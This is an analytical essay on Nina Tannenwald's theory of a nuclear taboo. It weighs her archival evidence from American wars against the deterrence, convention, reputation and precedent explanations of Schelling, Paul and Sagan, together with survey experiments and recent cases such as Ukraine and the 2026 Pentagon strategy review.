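# The nuclear taboo and the memory of Hiroshima: Nina Tannenwald's argument, its rivals and the AI analogy

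## What Tannenwald means by a nuclear taboo, and her evidence for it

The nuclear taboo is a shared belief that no state may be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, proposed the idea to help explain why no state has used one since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. She made the case in a 1999 article, *The Nuclear Taboo*, and at greater length in a 2007 book of the same name. By "use" she means dropping or launching a weapon other than in a test, so threats and the possession of an arsenal do not count. Carol Atkinson, who reviewed the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thinks this definition is incomplete because a state can benefit from its weapons without firing them, as a man does when he shows a stranger the gun in his waistband.

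Many well-informed people expected nuclear weapons to be used again after 1945. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, the highest-ranking American officer of the mid-1950s, predicting that the whole world would accept nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. At the height of the arms race in the 1980s, the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons. In some crises, leaders also thought an attack quite likely. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at one in three, and that American agencies in 2022 saw a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

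The restraint has so far outlasted the treaties. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that New START, which had limited American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026 and left the two countries with no binding limits. Eight months later, Williams (2026) still listed the nuclear taboo among the intact pillars of the nuclear order in *Disarmament by Replacement*.

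### What deterrence leaves unexplained

The usual explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh any gain. Two states that can devastate each other both have a reason not to strike first. Tannenwald accepts this account for the United States and the Soviet Union from about the late 1950s, when American territory started to become vulnerable to Soviet weapons, but she disputes that it explains every case of non-use.

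Fear of nuclear retaliation by the opponent cannot explain why nuclear powers held back in several wars. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had either a monopoly or an overwhelming lead, yet it fought a bloody war in Korea without using the bomb. In Vietnam it dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs and accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1991. Neither did Argentina when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, or the Afghan fighters who wore down the Soviet army.

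Deterrence should also have protected nuclear-armed states from attack by weaker ones, but several times it did not. China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina seized the Falklands from nuclear-armed Britain, and Iraq fired on American forces and Israel in 1991, even though the United States and Israel together had some 20,000 nuclear warheads. Tannenwald suggests that the attackers may have counted on a general abhorrence of nuclear weapons to prevent their use. Evidence for this would have to come from the Chinese, Argentine and Iraqi governments.

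Tannenwald also observes that most states without the bomb do not live in daily fear of nuclear attack, though they have no defence against one. And countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which could have built nuclear weapons and had no American guarantee of protection, chose not to. This last point supports her argument least. Reid Pauly, a nuclear scholar at Brown University, told Brailovska (2026), in *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence*, that the world has only nine nuclear-armed states because of a cooperative nonproliferation regime that great powers enforce, sometimes selectively. If Pauly is right, deterrence alone cannot explain why so few states have the bomb, but the rest of the explanation need not be a taboo on using it.

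### The belief and its effects

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for a given kind of actor. A taboo is an especially forceful norm that protects people from something they regard as dangerous. Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons, meaning their use against an opponent who has not used them. She distinguishes the taboo, which lies in people's beliefs about non-use, from non-use itself. If the taboo simply meant non-use, it could not explain non-use.

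The norm against using nuclear weapons resembles a taboo in two ways. It draws a bright line that forbids the use of a small battlefield weapon as well as a hydrogen bomb, and people expect something dreadful, or at least unforeseeable, to follow if anyone crosses it. In other ways it differs from a taboo. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, no law explicitly banned use, and the World Court had declined in 1996 to rule out every use by a state whose survival was at stake. The norm also doesn't forbid owning the weapons or preparing to fire them. A Hindu who observes the taboo on beef does not keep beef at home, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to hold nuclear arsenals pending disarmament.

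Tannenwald keeps the word "taboo" because political and military leaders used it themselves as early as the 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use. She reasons that if leaders think a taboo exists, that belief can affect what they do. She concedes that the early norm lacked the absolute, unthinking quality the word suggests, and acquired more of it over time.

Tannenwald argues that the taboo has three kinds of effect. The regulative effect is to restrain states from using nuclear weapons first. Constitutive effects shape the categories in which people think, including their idea of who they are. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a class that included atomic bombs and lethal chemical and biological weapons, but not ordinary explosives. After that it was harder to speak of an atomic bomb as merely a larger bomb. Permissive effects are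 side effects, in which condemnation of one weapon shields others from scrutiny. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, and very many civilians later died of disease and lack of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald thinks the stigma on nuclear weapons helped make such methods look acceptable by comparison.

### What the records should show

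Tannenwald tests the idea by asking what declassified documents, memoirs and interviews should contain if each explanation were correct. Her main opponents are realists, who explain international politics by power and material interest. If only material factors mattered, officials would have weighed the risk of escalation, the number of bombs in stock, the military value of the targets and the alternatives. They would have judged the nuclear option by its consequences for American interests, without asking whether it was wrong.

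If a taboo influenced decisions, Tannenwald expects the records to contain "taboo talk", meaning explicit references to a prohibition. She calls this talk instrumental when officials treat the taboo as a constraint imposed by others, for instance by warning that allies would be outraged. She calls it substantive when officials hold the belief themselves and say that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong, or that "we just don't do things like this". On her reading, Nixon felt instrumental restraint but hardly any substantive restraint. She also looks at who bears the burden of proof, which shifts from opponents of a nuclear attack to its advocates as a taboo grows.

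Much of Tannenwald's evidence comes from secret meetings, and some of it from men who resented the taboo and wanted to be rid of it. Those men had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own plans. This is her best answer to the obvious objection that politicians like to sound moral whether or not they mean it.

She applies the test to four American wars. The United States makes a good subject because it has considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other state, and it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation in any of the four wars.

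Tannenwald finds no taboo in her first case, the use of the bomb against Japan in 1945. Officials had assumed from the start that they would use the bomb on Germany when it was ready, and after Germany surrendered they assumed, almost without making a decision, that they would use it on Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. American aircraft had already burned Tokyo in a raid that killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as the bomb killed immediately in Hiroshima. A few scientists and officials had misgivings, but the burden of proof was on them, and most Americans approved of the bombing afterwards.

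President Truman's view changed quickly. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He then kept the bomb out of military hands. According to a *Staff Study* (1952) by National Security Council staff, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave ownership of all fissionable material to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which was to deliver weapons to the armed forces when the president directed it to.

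### Korea, 1950–53

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. At the end of November a large Chinese army entered the war and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the year before but could still do little harm to the United States. Leaders who regarded the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon would have had reason to use it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, had military reasons for not using atomic weapons in Korea. The stock of bombs was small, and they wanted it for the defence of Europe. They saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that an atomic attack might be indecisive, and that a disappointing result would weaken the bomb as a deterrent elsewhere. A realist can treat these reasons as a full explanation, since they appear sufficient and none of them is moral.

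But even before the Chinese offensive, officials were also worrying about how the world would see the bomb. On 8 November 1950 an officer in the State Department's Far Eastern bureau wrote that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve identical military results and still affect world opinion in vastly different ways. The bomb, he wrote, had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The memorandum is nearly ideal evidence for Tannenwald because the writer holds the physical damage constant and still finds a difference, which lies in what people think of the weapon. This is instrumental taboo talk, since he warns that others would exploit American use of the bomb but does not call its use wrong.

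Three weeks later Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering using the bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington for talks. American diplomats at the United Nations passed on the charge that the United States would use methods of mass destruction on Asians but not on Europeans. In *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), Canada's Department of External Affairs contrasted the public's dread of the bomb with the military view of it as "just another weapon", and advised that using it in Korea would endanger the Western alliance. The Department also objected to wasting the ultimate strategic weapon in a secondary theatre, an argument close to that of the American Joint Chiefs. The Chiefs advised against using the bomb except in the most compelling military circumstances, citing world opinion as well as battlefield conditions and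 the risk of escalation. By the end of 1950 both soldiers and diplomats were citing public opinion alongside military reasons for not using the bomb.

Officers disagreed about whether Korea offered suitable targets, and Tannenwald noticed that those who favoured using the bomb found good targets while those who opposed it found none. Hardly anyone argued that the targets were excellent but that the bomb should not be used. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field, that Korea had offered many large targets. An annex to the study, *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target*, describes three Chinese divisions that appeared to be camped around a village on 25 November 1950. A single bomb exploding in the air that night could have destroyed them as a fighting force, but the annex rates the intelligence behind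 this as of a low order only. A later operation, Hudson Harbor, confirmed how hard it was to find masses of enemy troops in time to strike them.

The difficulty was therefore real, but Tannenwald argues that Truman was partly responsible for it, because his distaste for the weapon had slowed planning and training for battlefield use in the years before the war. She says only that inhibitions "may have delayed readiness", and she is right to be cautious, because a small stockpile and an untrained army could also have had ordinary causes.

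The evidence for personal conviction in these years comes mostly from later recollection. Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, recalled that Truman refused to use nuclear weapons to destroy a dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief had dropped the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal on the dam, leaving only a small scar, and reported that only nuclear weapons could do the job. But Truman's opposition to using them was conditional. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received authority for an atomic strike in retaliation for a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea.

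The pressure that restrained Truman in the winter of 1950 came chiefly from allies and from Asia. According to the *Small Wars Journal* article *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, a majority of Americans supported atomic use in Korea in November 1951. Tannenwald says the American public's opposition to first use was not settled until 1954.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to win acceptance for small nuclear weapons as ordinary ones, a policy that Tannenwald calls conventionalization. By then the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer much of a constraint. Still, in the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from early 1953, General Collins of the Joint Chiefs is "very skeptical" about atomic weapons in Korea. The enemy had dug in along a 150-mile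 front, he said, and recent tests had shown that well-entrenched men could survive close to an explosion. The Chiefs thought the bomb would be highly advantageous outside Korea, against China.

Eisenhower and Dulles worried most about public opinion. According to the State Department's minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 31 March 1953, they agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", and Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time. Their private complaint about a constraint they thought unjustified is the strongest evidence in the Korean case that the constraint existed.

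The minutes are less clear about what the constraint consisted of. When one participant urged using a couple of atomic weapons in Korea, Eisenhower answered that perhaps they should, but that the allies would take it very badly because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. The allies' objection, as he described it, rested on material interest. In late 1953, State Department minutes show Dulles reporting "very stubborn resistance" from Britain and France to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists renewed the war in Korea. Either fear or moral abhorrence could explain that resistance. Tannenwald describes public opposition in general as a mixture of self-interested fear, horror and moral condemnation.

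The taboo did not settle the outcome in 1953 either. In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, to take effect the following year if peace talks failed. The plan called for mustard gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and atomic weapons to kill them in the open. A few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald argues that the taboo kept the United States from using the bomb casually, which gained time, and she attributes the rest of the outcome partly to Chinese decisions and good fortune.

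### Vietnam and the Persian Gulf

By the 1960s many officials had come to believe in the prohibition themselves. The United States had plenty of warheads and could have used small ones to destroy ports, bridges and railways in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply had played little part in the decision not to use them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which he would consider using them, and later said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. His advice contradicted declared American policy, which relied on threatening first use.

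The most telling episode involves Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. In 1965 Cohen described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to drive metal projectiles at the enemy, so that the target would suffer only conventional effects. The planners unanimously opposed them, even when he moved the explosion to the United States. Cohen concluded that the taboo was against detonating a nuclear device in anger at all. He wrote this account years later, as a frustrated advocate, but military drawbacks can't easily explain the planners' opposition, which is what we would expect if they saw a bright line against any nuclear use.

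Officials also feared that an attack on North Vietnam would bring in China and force the United States to use nuclear weapons first, though the Joint Chiefs thought this risk was much smaller than the civilians did. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson in 1965 that using nuclear weapons against China would create pressure for Soviet involvement and expose the United States to the charge that it used such weapons only on non-whites. When General William Westmoreland set up a secret group in 1968 to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, Washington closed it down for fear of a leak.

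Richard Nixon had few scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that possibly included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald interprets this as evidence that the taboo constrained Nixon even though he did not share it. But most of Duck Hook was conventional bombing, and the protesters opposed the war as a whole, which weakens the case.

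Nuclear weapons might have been militarily useful in the 1991 war against Iraq, because troops were massed in empty desert with few civilians nearby. Planners examined nuclear options for retaliating against a chemical or biological attack, but political leaders never deliberated on them. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even in response to a chemical attack. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled telling the defence secretary, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Meanwhile, American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, and officials publicly hinted at a nuclear response that they had privately ruled out.

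A realist would say that the coalition did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald agrees, but replies that this does not explain why everyone ranked them as a last resort, and that the United States had such good conventional weapons partly because the stigma had pushed it to develop them. Still, this case is hard to count as strong evidence, because on her scheme a fully developed taboo becomes an unspoken assumption, so silence can support the theory just as talk of a taboo does. An army that is winning comfortably also has little reason to discuss nuclear weapons. Sununu's remark and Bush's decision are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of debate.

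### How much she claims

Tannenwald argues that the taboo is necessary to explain the whole pattern of non-use since 1945, though she does not claim that it is the sole cause or that it explains most of the pattern. She holds that norms make some courses of action more likely and others less so, and that without the stigma there would probably have been some nuclear use during the Cold War. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 2010 interview with *SGI Quarterly*, she said that deterrence is an important part of the explanation but insufficient on its own. Her claim is therefore compatible with a case like Korea in 1953, where nuclear weapons went unused in large part because the war ended.

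The taboo's influence is also difficult to prove, because nobody can observe the causes of an event that did not happen. During the decades without nuclear attacks, the great powers also fought no conventional wars with one another, two superpowers dominated world politics, and Europe was divided into accepted spheres of influence. The political scientists James Lee Ray and John Mueller have suggested that a growing aversion to major war in general may explain the absence of both nuclear attacks and great-power wars. Tannenwald answers that smaller wars continued throughout, and that deterrence is least able to explain why nuclear weapons were not used in them.

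Material and moral causes are also hard to separate. A president may see public opposition as a political risk, but the public may be opposed because it thinks the weapon immoral. Similarly, a lack of military readiness may result from moral objections to preparing. Tannenwald uses this overlap to argue that some factors realists count as material already reflect the norm. But it also prevents her from measuring how much the norm contributed, and a sceptic may object that almost any obstacle could be counted as evidence for a taboo if its causes are traced back far enough. Thomas Schelling, T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan have each explained the restraint differently, and researchers have since turned to survey experiments and war games to separate the explanations. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a more recent article, describes this shift.

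All four cases are American, and Tannenwald allows that an open democracy may be an easy place to find a norm having an effect. Kristina Spohr Readman, a historian who reviewed *The Nuclear Taboo*, wanted to know far more about the Kremlin's internal thinking. Tannenwald lists Soviet restraint in Afghanistan among the things that fear of retaliation cannot explain, but her American records cannot show why Moscow did not use nuclear weapons there.

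## Deterrence, convention or reputation: rival explanations of non-use

Four other accounts of non-use are easy to confuse with Tannenwald's and with one another. Some realists think leaders hold back only because they fear nuclear retaliation. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 2005, thought leaders hold back because everyone has come to treat nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, thinks leaders fear for their country's reputation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks they fear that other states would follow their example.

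### Retaliation alone

The realist Kenneth Waltz based his view of deterrence on uncertainty. In the summary given by *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul 1995), a state will not attack a nuclear-armed opponent because it might suffer severe damage and could do nothing to limit it. The attacker does not have to be sure that the opponent would use the bomb. John Mearsheimer, another realist, reasoned similarly in 1993 when he urged Ukraine to keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

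Tannenwald objects to the deterrence explanation that nuclear powers also did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. But such an enemy may have a nuclear-armed ally. Paul thinks fear of upsetting the balance between the superpowers may have been a key reason for American restraint in Korea and Vietnam and for Soviet restraint in Afghanistan.

Attacks by weaker states on nuclear powers are harder for Waltz to explain. Paul counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1950 to 1991, and in five of them the non-nuclear side began the war or launched a major assault. He also cites D. S. Geller's study of 393 international confrontations between 1946 and 1976. Geller found no sign that the bomb made non-nuclear states more cautious in disputes with nuclear ones.

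### Schelling's convention

Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, gives the taboo a large part of the credit for non-use, although many readers think of him as a deterrence theorist because he worked out much of the theory of nuclear threats. He offers retaliation as the motive only for the two superpowers' restraint towards each other. His other cases all concern opponents without nuclear weapons.

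A convention, in Schelling's sense, is a practice that people keep up as if they had agreed to it. He thinks nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so explosive power could no longer explain why leaders treated nuclear weapons as a separate category.

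A convention of this kind needs a limit that everybody can recognize. If two armies tried to limit themselves to small nuclear weapons, neither could be sure what the other regarded as small, and the fighting would have no natural stopping place. A rule against using any nuclear weapons avoids this problem. Strategists called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons the firebreak, after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading.

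The argument was used against the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings. Opponents feared that its milder effects would tempt commanders to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, and that larger weapons would follow by small steps. Schelling thought this argument valid, whether or not it should have been decisive. He also recalled a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without argument because they wanted even useful nuclear explosions to remain unacceptable.

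Schelling found similar limits elsewhere in war. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria kept to this understanding by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

Schelling also thought the restraint grows stronger with time. In September 1964 President Johnson said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used the atom against another, and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". He took Johnson to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment in non-use over those years, which a single use would put at risk. On this reading, a president in 1964 had more to lose by using a nuclear weapon than a president in 1950, even with the same weapon and target.

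It is unclear whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if someone had broken it. Schelling asks whether, if Nixon had used even a few nuclear weapons in Vietnam, the Soviet Union would have refrained from using them in Afghanistan, or Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands, and answers that we do not know. The horror of Hiroshima might have returned with greater force. Or the weapons might have proved effective against an enemy who had none, and perhaps even have seemed to save lives. He adds that much might have depended on how carefully the user limited them to military targets. If so, a restrained and successful strike could do more harm to the convention than an atrocity.

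Tannenwald objects that Schelling does not trace how people came to see nuclear weapons as different. A game theorist can call non-use a focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out. Tannenwald replies that non-use stood out only after a long political struggle, in which activists and non-nuclear states pressed for a ban and the American government resisted one.

### Reputation and precedent

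Paul sets out his own explanation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) and defends it against Tannenwald's in a later article, *Taboo or tradition?* (2010). He argues that the material effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that using the bomb would badly damage a state's reputation. Leaders who foresee that damage hold back even when nobody can retaliate, which Paul calls self-deterrence. Repeated restraint then becomes a tradition, to which he gives only partial credit for the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states.

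Deterrence theorists usually use "reputation" to mean a name for carrying out threats. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, is more concerned with how highly other states regard a country. A leader who weighs a loss of esteem against other interests may decide the loss is worth accepting, so Paul expects the tradition to give way if circumstances become pressing enough.

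Sagan also prefers the word "tradition". Tannenwald quotes him as attributing non-use less to an internalized taboo than to "longer-term material factors" and "concerns about precedent setting". In Paul's account leaders worry about their reputation, whereas in Sagan's they worry that using nuclear weapons would encourage others to do the same. A leader indifferent to foreign opinion would still have that reason for restraint, provided that his own country or its allies were vulnerable to nuclear attack.

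### Korea, the Falklands and Afghanistan

These differences lead to different expectations about three wars in which a nuclear power fought an enemy without the bomb.

| Account | Korea, 1950–53 | Falklands, 1982 | Afghanistan, 1979–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation alone | The United States holds back only if it fears a Soviet response; China stays out | Britain has no reason to hold back; Argentina does not invade | The Soviet Union holds back only if it fears an American response |
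| Schelling's convention | Restraint is weak after five years of non-use | Restraint is strong after 37 years | Restraint is strong, and leaders hardly consider nuclear use |
| Paul's tradition | Restraint depends on how strongly allies and Asian states object | Britain holds back because the islands are not worth the disgrace, and Argentina counts on this | The Soviet Union holds back to keep the goodwill of smaller states |
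| Sagan's prudence | Restraint is weak, because hardly anyone else has the bomb | Britain holds back for fear that others would follow its example | Restraint is strong, because NATO and China could follow the Soviet example |

The Korean records fit Paul best, since objections from allies and from Asia appear throughout them. They offer less support for Sagan. Schelling did not recall American officials or the public worrying much about destroying a future tradition of non-use. His memory of the war was imperfect, though. He placed Attlee's December 1950 visit to Washington before the Inchon landing, which took place that September.

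Some evidence about the Falklands comes from the attacker's side. Relying on interviews in Buenos Aires in 1990, Paul reports that the Argentine junta considered the chance of a British nuclear strike and dismissed it, reasoning that Britain would have incurred the world's wrath and that the superpowers would have stepped in to prevent it. This supports both Paul and Tannenwald, but only moderately. The interviews took place eight years after the war, the junta had not expected Britain to fight for the islands, and Argentine expectations cannot show why Britain held back. British ships reportedly carried nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic, perhaps only because the navy had no time to unload them.

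Paul found a similar calculation in Egypt, which attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel reportedly had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons. Egyptian leaders confined their plan to the occupied Sinai because they believed Israel would use the bomb only if its heartland were in grave danger. Deterrence therefore probably helped to keep the war small, though it did not prevent it.

Afghanistan is the hardest of the three to interpret without Soviet records. Schelling believed that nuclear use there "wouldn't even have been thought of", but his evidence was that he had never read or heard any public discussion of it. Tannenwald notes that from about 1977 Moscow was campaigning for a joint pledge of no first use, which a nuclear threat in Afghanistan would have contradicted. This fits Paul's account. Sagan's account fits the Soviet Union's heavy spending on conventional forces since the late 1960s, which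 was meant to avoid having to start a nuclear exchange in Europe.

### Can states plan to break a taboo?

Paul objects to the word "taboo" mainly because, he argues, a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it. Nuclear states have strategies that call for using nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, and in many crises they have considered doing so. Paul had used the word himself in his 1995 article, but in what he called a figurative and loose sense.

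Tannenwald had answered a version of this objection in 2005. She argued that prohibitions seldom appear fully formed and that they work by making exceptions harder to justify. In her view, nuclear use has become unthinkable in many situations where officials once considered it, and for almost every purpose except as a last resort. She conceded that states with a fully robust taboo would stop preparing for nuclear war and give up their arsenals. Her reply shows that a norm can exist alongside war plans, but it gives weaker support for calling that norm a "taboo".

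Sagan instead argues that a violation easily disrupts a tradition, while a taboo is more robust. Tannenwald accepts this test and thinks non-use can pass it. She points out that the sexual abuse of children by Catholic priests, often with the connivance of their superiors, did not make such abuse acceptable. If terrorists or an isolated regime used a nuclear weapon, other states could treat the attack as an aberration, and revulsion at nuclear use could grow stronger. A deliberate attack by a major power such as the United States would be a much harder case. The outcome would depend on whether the attacker's survival was at stake, how many civilians died, and how other governments responded.

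But she concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than most. A nuclear attack is very public, and the society of states is small and has few ways to contain a violation. Even a limited use might set a precedent and destroy the taboo. This brings her close to Sagan on what would happen after an attack. They still disagree about motive, since she insists that leaders felt and spoke of an obligation, and did not merely calculate.

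Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, compared the norm of nuclear non-use with the earlier norm against strategic bombing. Countries that had condemned the bombing of cities burned Tokyo and Dresden only a few years later. Gibbons and Lieber argued that a norm's durability depends on whether it rests mainly on moral or on strategic logic, and concluded that the norm of nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts think.

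### Surveys and war games

Researchers have tried to measure the taboo's strength by asking people to choose between nuclear and conventional strikes. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the chance of conventional success fell to 45%, about half did.

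A taboo should not give way so easily to a gain in effectiveness. Those who still opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Sagan explains non-use the same way, and the experiment is the best evidence for his explanation.

Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked Americans to imagine a war in which Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and an American invasion had stalled. The president could fight on and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. About 48% preferred it when it would kill two million, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president chose it. In another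 version, the alternative to fighting on was a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about two-thirds preferred the raid. The roughly 11-point gap between the conventional and nuclear versions suggests that Americans have a modest aversion specific to nuclear weapons.

*Kettles of Hawks* (2022), a survey by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found considerable support for nuclear use in Britain, France and Israel, as well as in the United States, when it offered a military advantage.

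The usual reply to survey evidence is that presidents and generals, not the public, decide on nuclear attacks. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) draws on records of war games that American officials and officers played from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. This is better evidence about leaders than any survey, though it comes from the same country and much the same period as Tannenwald's archives. Since nobody dies in a game, one might expect players to use the bomb more readily than they would in a real war.

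Even so, the surveys create a difficulty for Tannenwald. She argues in part that public opinion restrained leaders who, like Nixon, had few scruples of their own. If a modern president came to believe that most voters would approve of a nuclear strike, that restraint would be much weaker, and non-use would then depend on leaders' own beliefs, foreign opinion, and fear of what other states might do.

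### Ukraine and the new American strategy

Russia's war in Ukraine is the most serious recent test, because a nuclear power was losing ground to a country without the bomb. President Putin threatened outside powers on the first day of the invasion in February 2022 and raised the readiness of his nuclear forces three days later (Podvig 2026, *The limits of nuclear threats*). That autumn, with its army in retreat, Russia annexed the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to defend them with all available means. Bunn cites an American estimate of a 50% risk of nuclear use, but Ukrainian forces never came close enough to Crimea to test it.

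The leaders of China and India responded to Russia's threats by speaking out against any use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2022 the G20 declared both their use and the threat of it "inadmissible". Russia answered that its doctrine allowed nuclear use only when the existence of the state was in danger, and that this rule could not be interpreted broadly. Even Sergey Karaganov, who has called for a nuclear strike on a NATO country, admitted in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain itself to the "World Majority".

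This favours Paul's account, since Russia needed the goodwill of the governments that objected. Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons are essentially unusable, but that goes beyond the evidence, since he acknowledges that no outsider knows for certain whether Russian leaders considered using them. The United States and its allies were among the loudest objectors, so fear of a military response may also have played a part. In November 2024 Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine to cover a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

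In 2025, India and Pakistan fought with aircraft, missiles and drones on a scale that Bunn calls unprecedented between nuclear-armed states. Neither used a nuclear weapon, but each could have retaliated against the other, so Waltz's deterrence explanation is enough to account for why neither did.

The expiry of New START does not clearly favour any of the accounts, because the treaty did not forbid the use of nuclear weapons. It may matter most on Schelling's view. He valued a treaty banning nuclear tests chiefly because nearly 200 ratifications would strengthen the convention against use, and by the same reasoning the end of a treaty could weaken that convention. Woolf suggests that the nuclear powers could partly offset the loss by reissuing their past statements on the dangers of unrestrained competition.

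The Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy bears more directly on the taboo. Officials announced the review in March 2026 and said in August that it would recommend more options for limited nuclear war, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wants the president to have "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises in which America's survival is not at stake. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said the aim was to make adversaries less likely to use such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). In November, Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reported that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley had called on the defence secretary to drop the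 plans.

Colby's reasoning is closest to the realists', because he matches the weapon to the interest at stake and does not treat nuclear weapons as forbidden. A plan to answer an enemy's nuclear attack would not breach the taboo, which covers only first use. However, the Arms Control Association asks whether the United States will come to rely on threats to start a nuclear war to defend its regional interests. Schelling warned in 2005 that if the United States advertised its readiness to use nuclear weapons, it would weaken an inhibition that worked in its favour.

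## How the memory of Hiroshima came to support restraint

Schelling hoped the world would judge that any country using nuclear weapons had violated "the legacy of Hiroshima". In 1945 the bombing had no such legacy. Shortly after the war about 86% of Americans approved of it, according to Tannenwald, and only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested. Truman at first presented the bomb as repayment for Pearl Harbor and for Japanese atrocities. He first argued in October that it had saved American lives, which became the standard defence.

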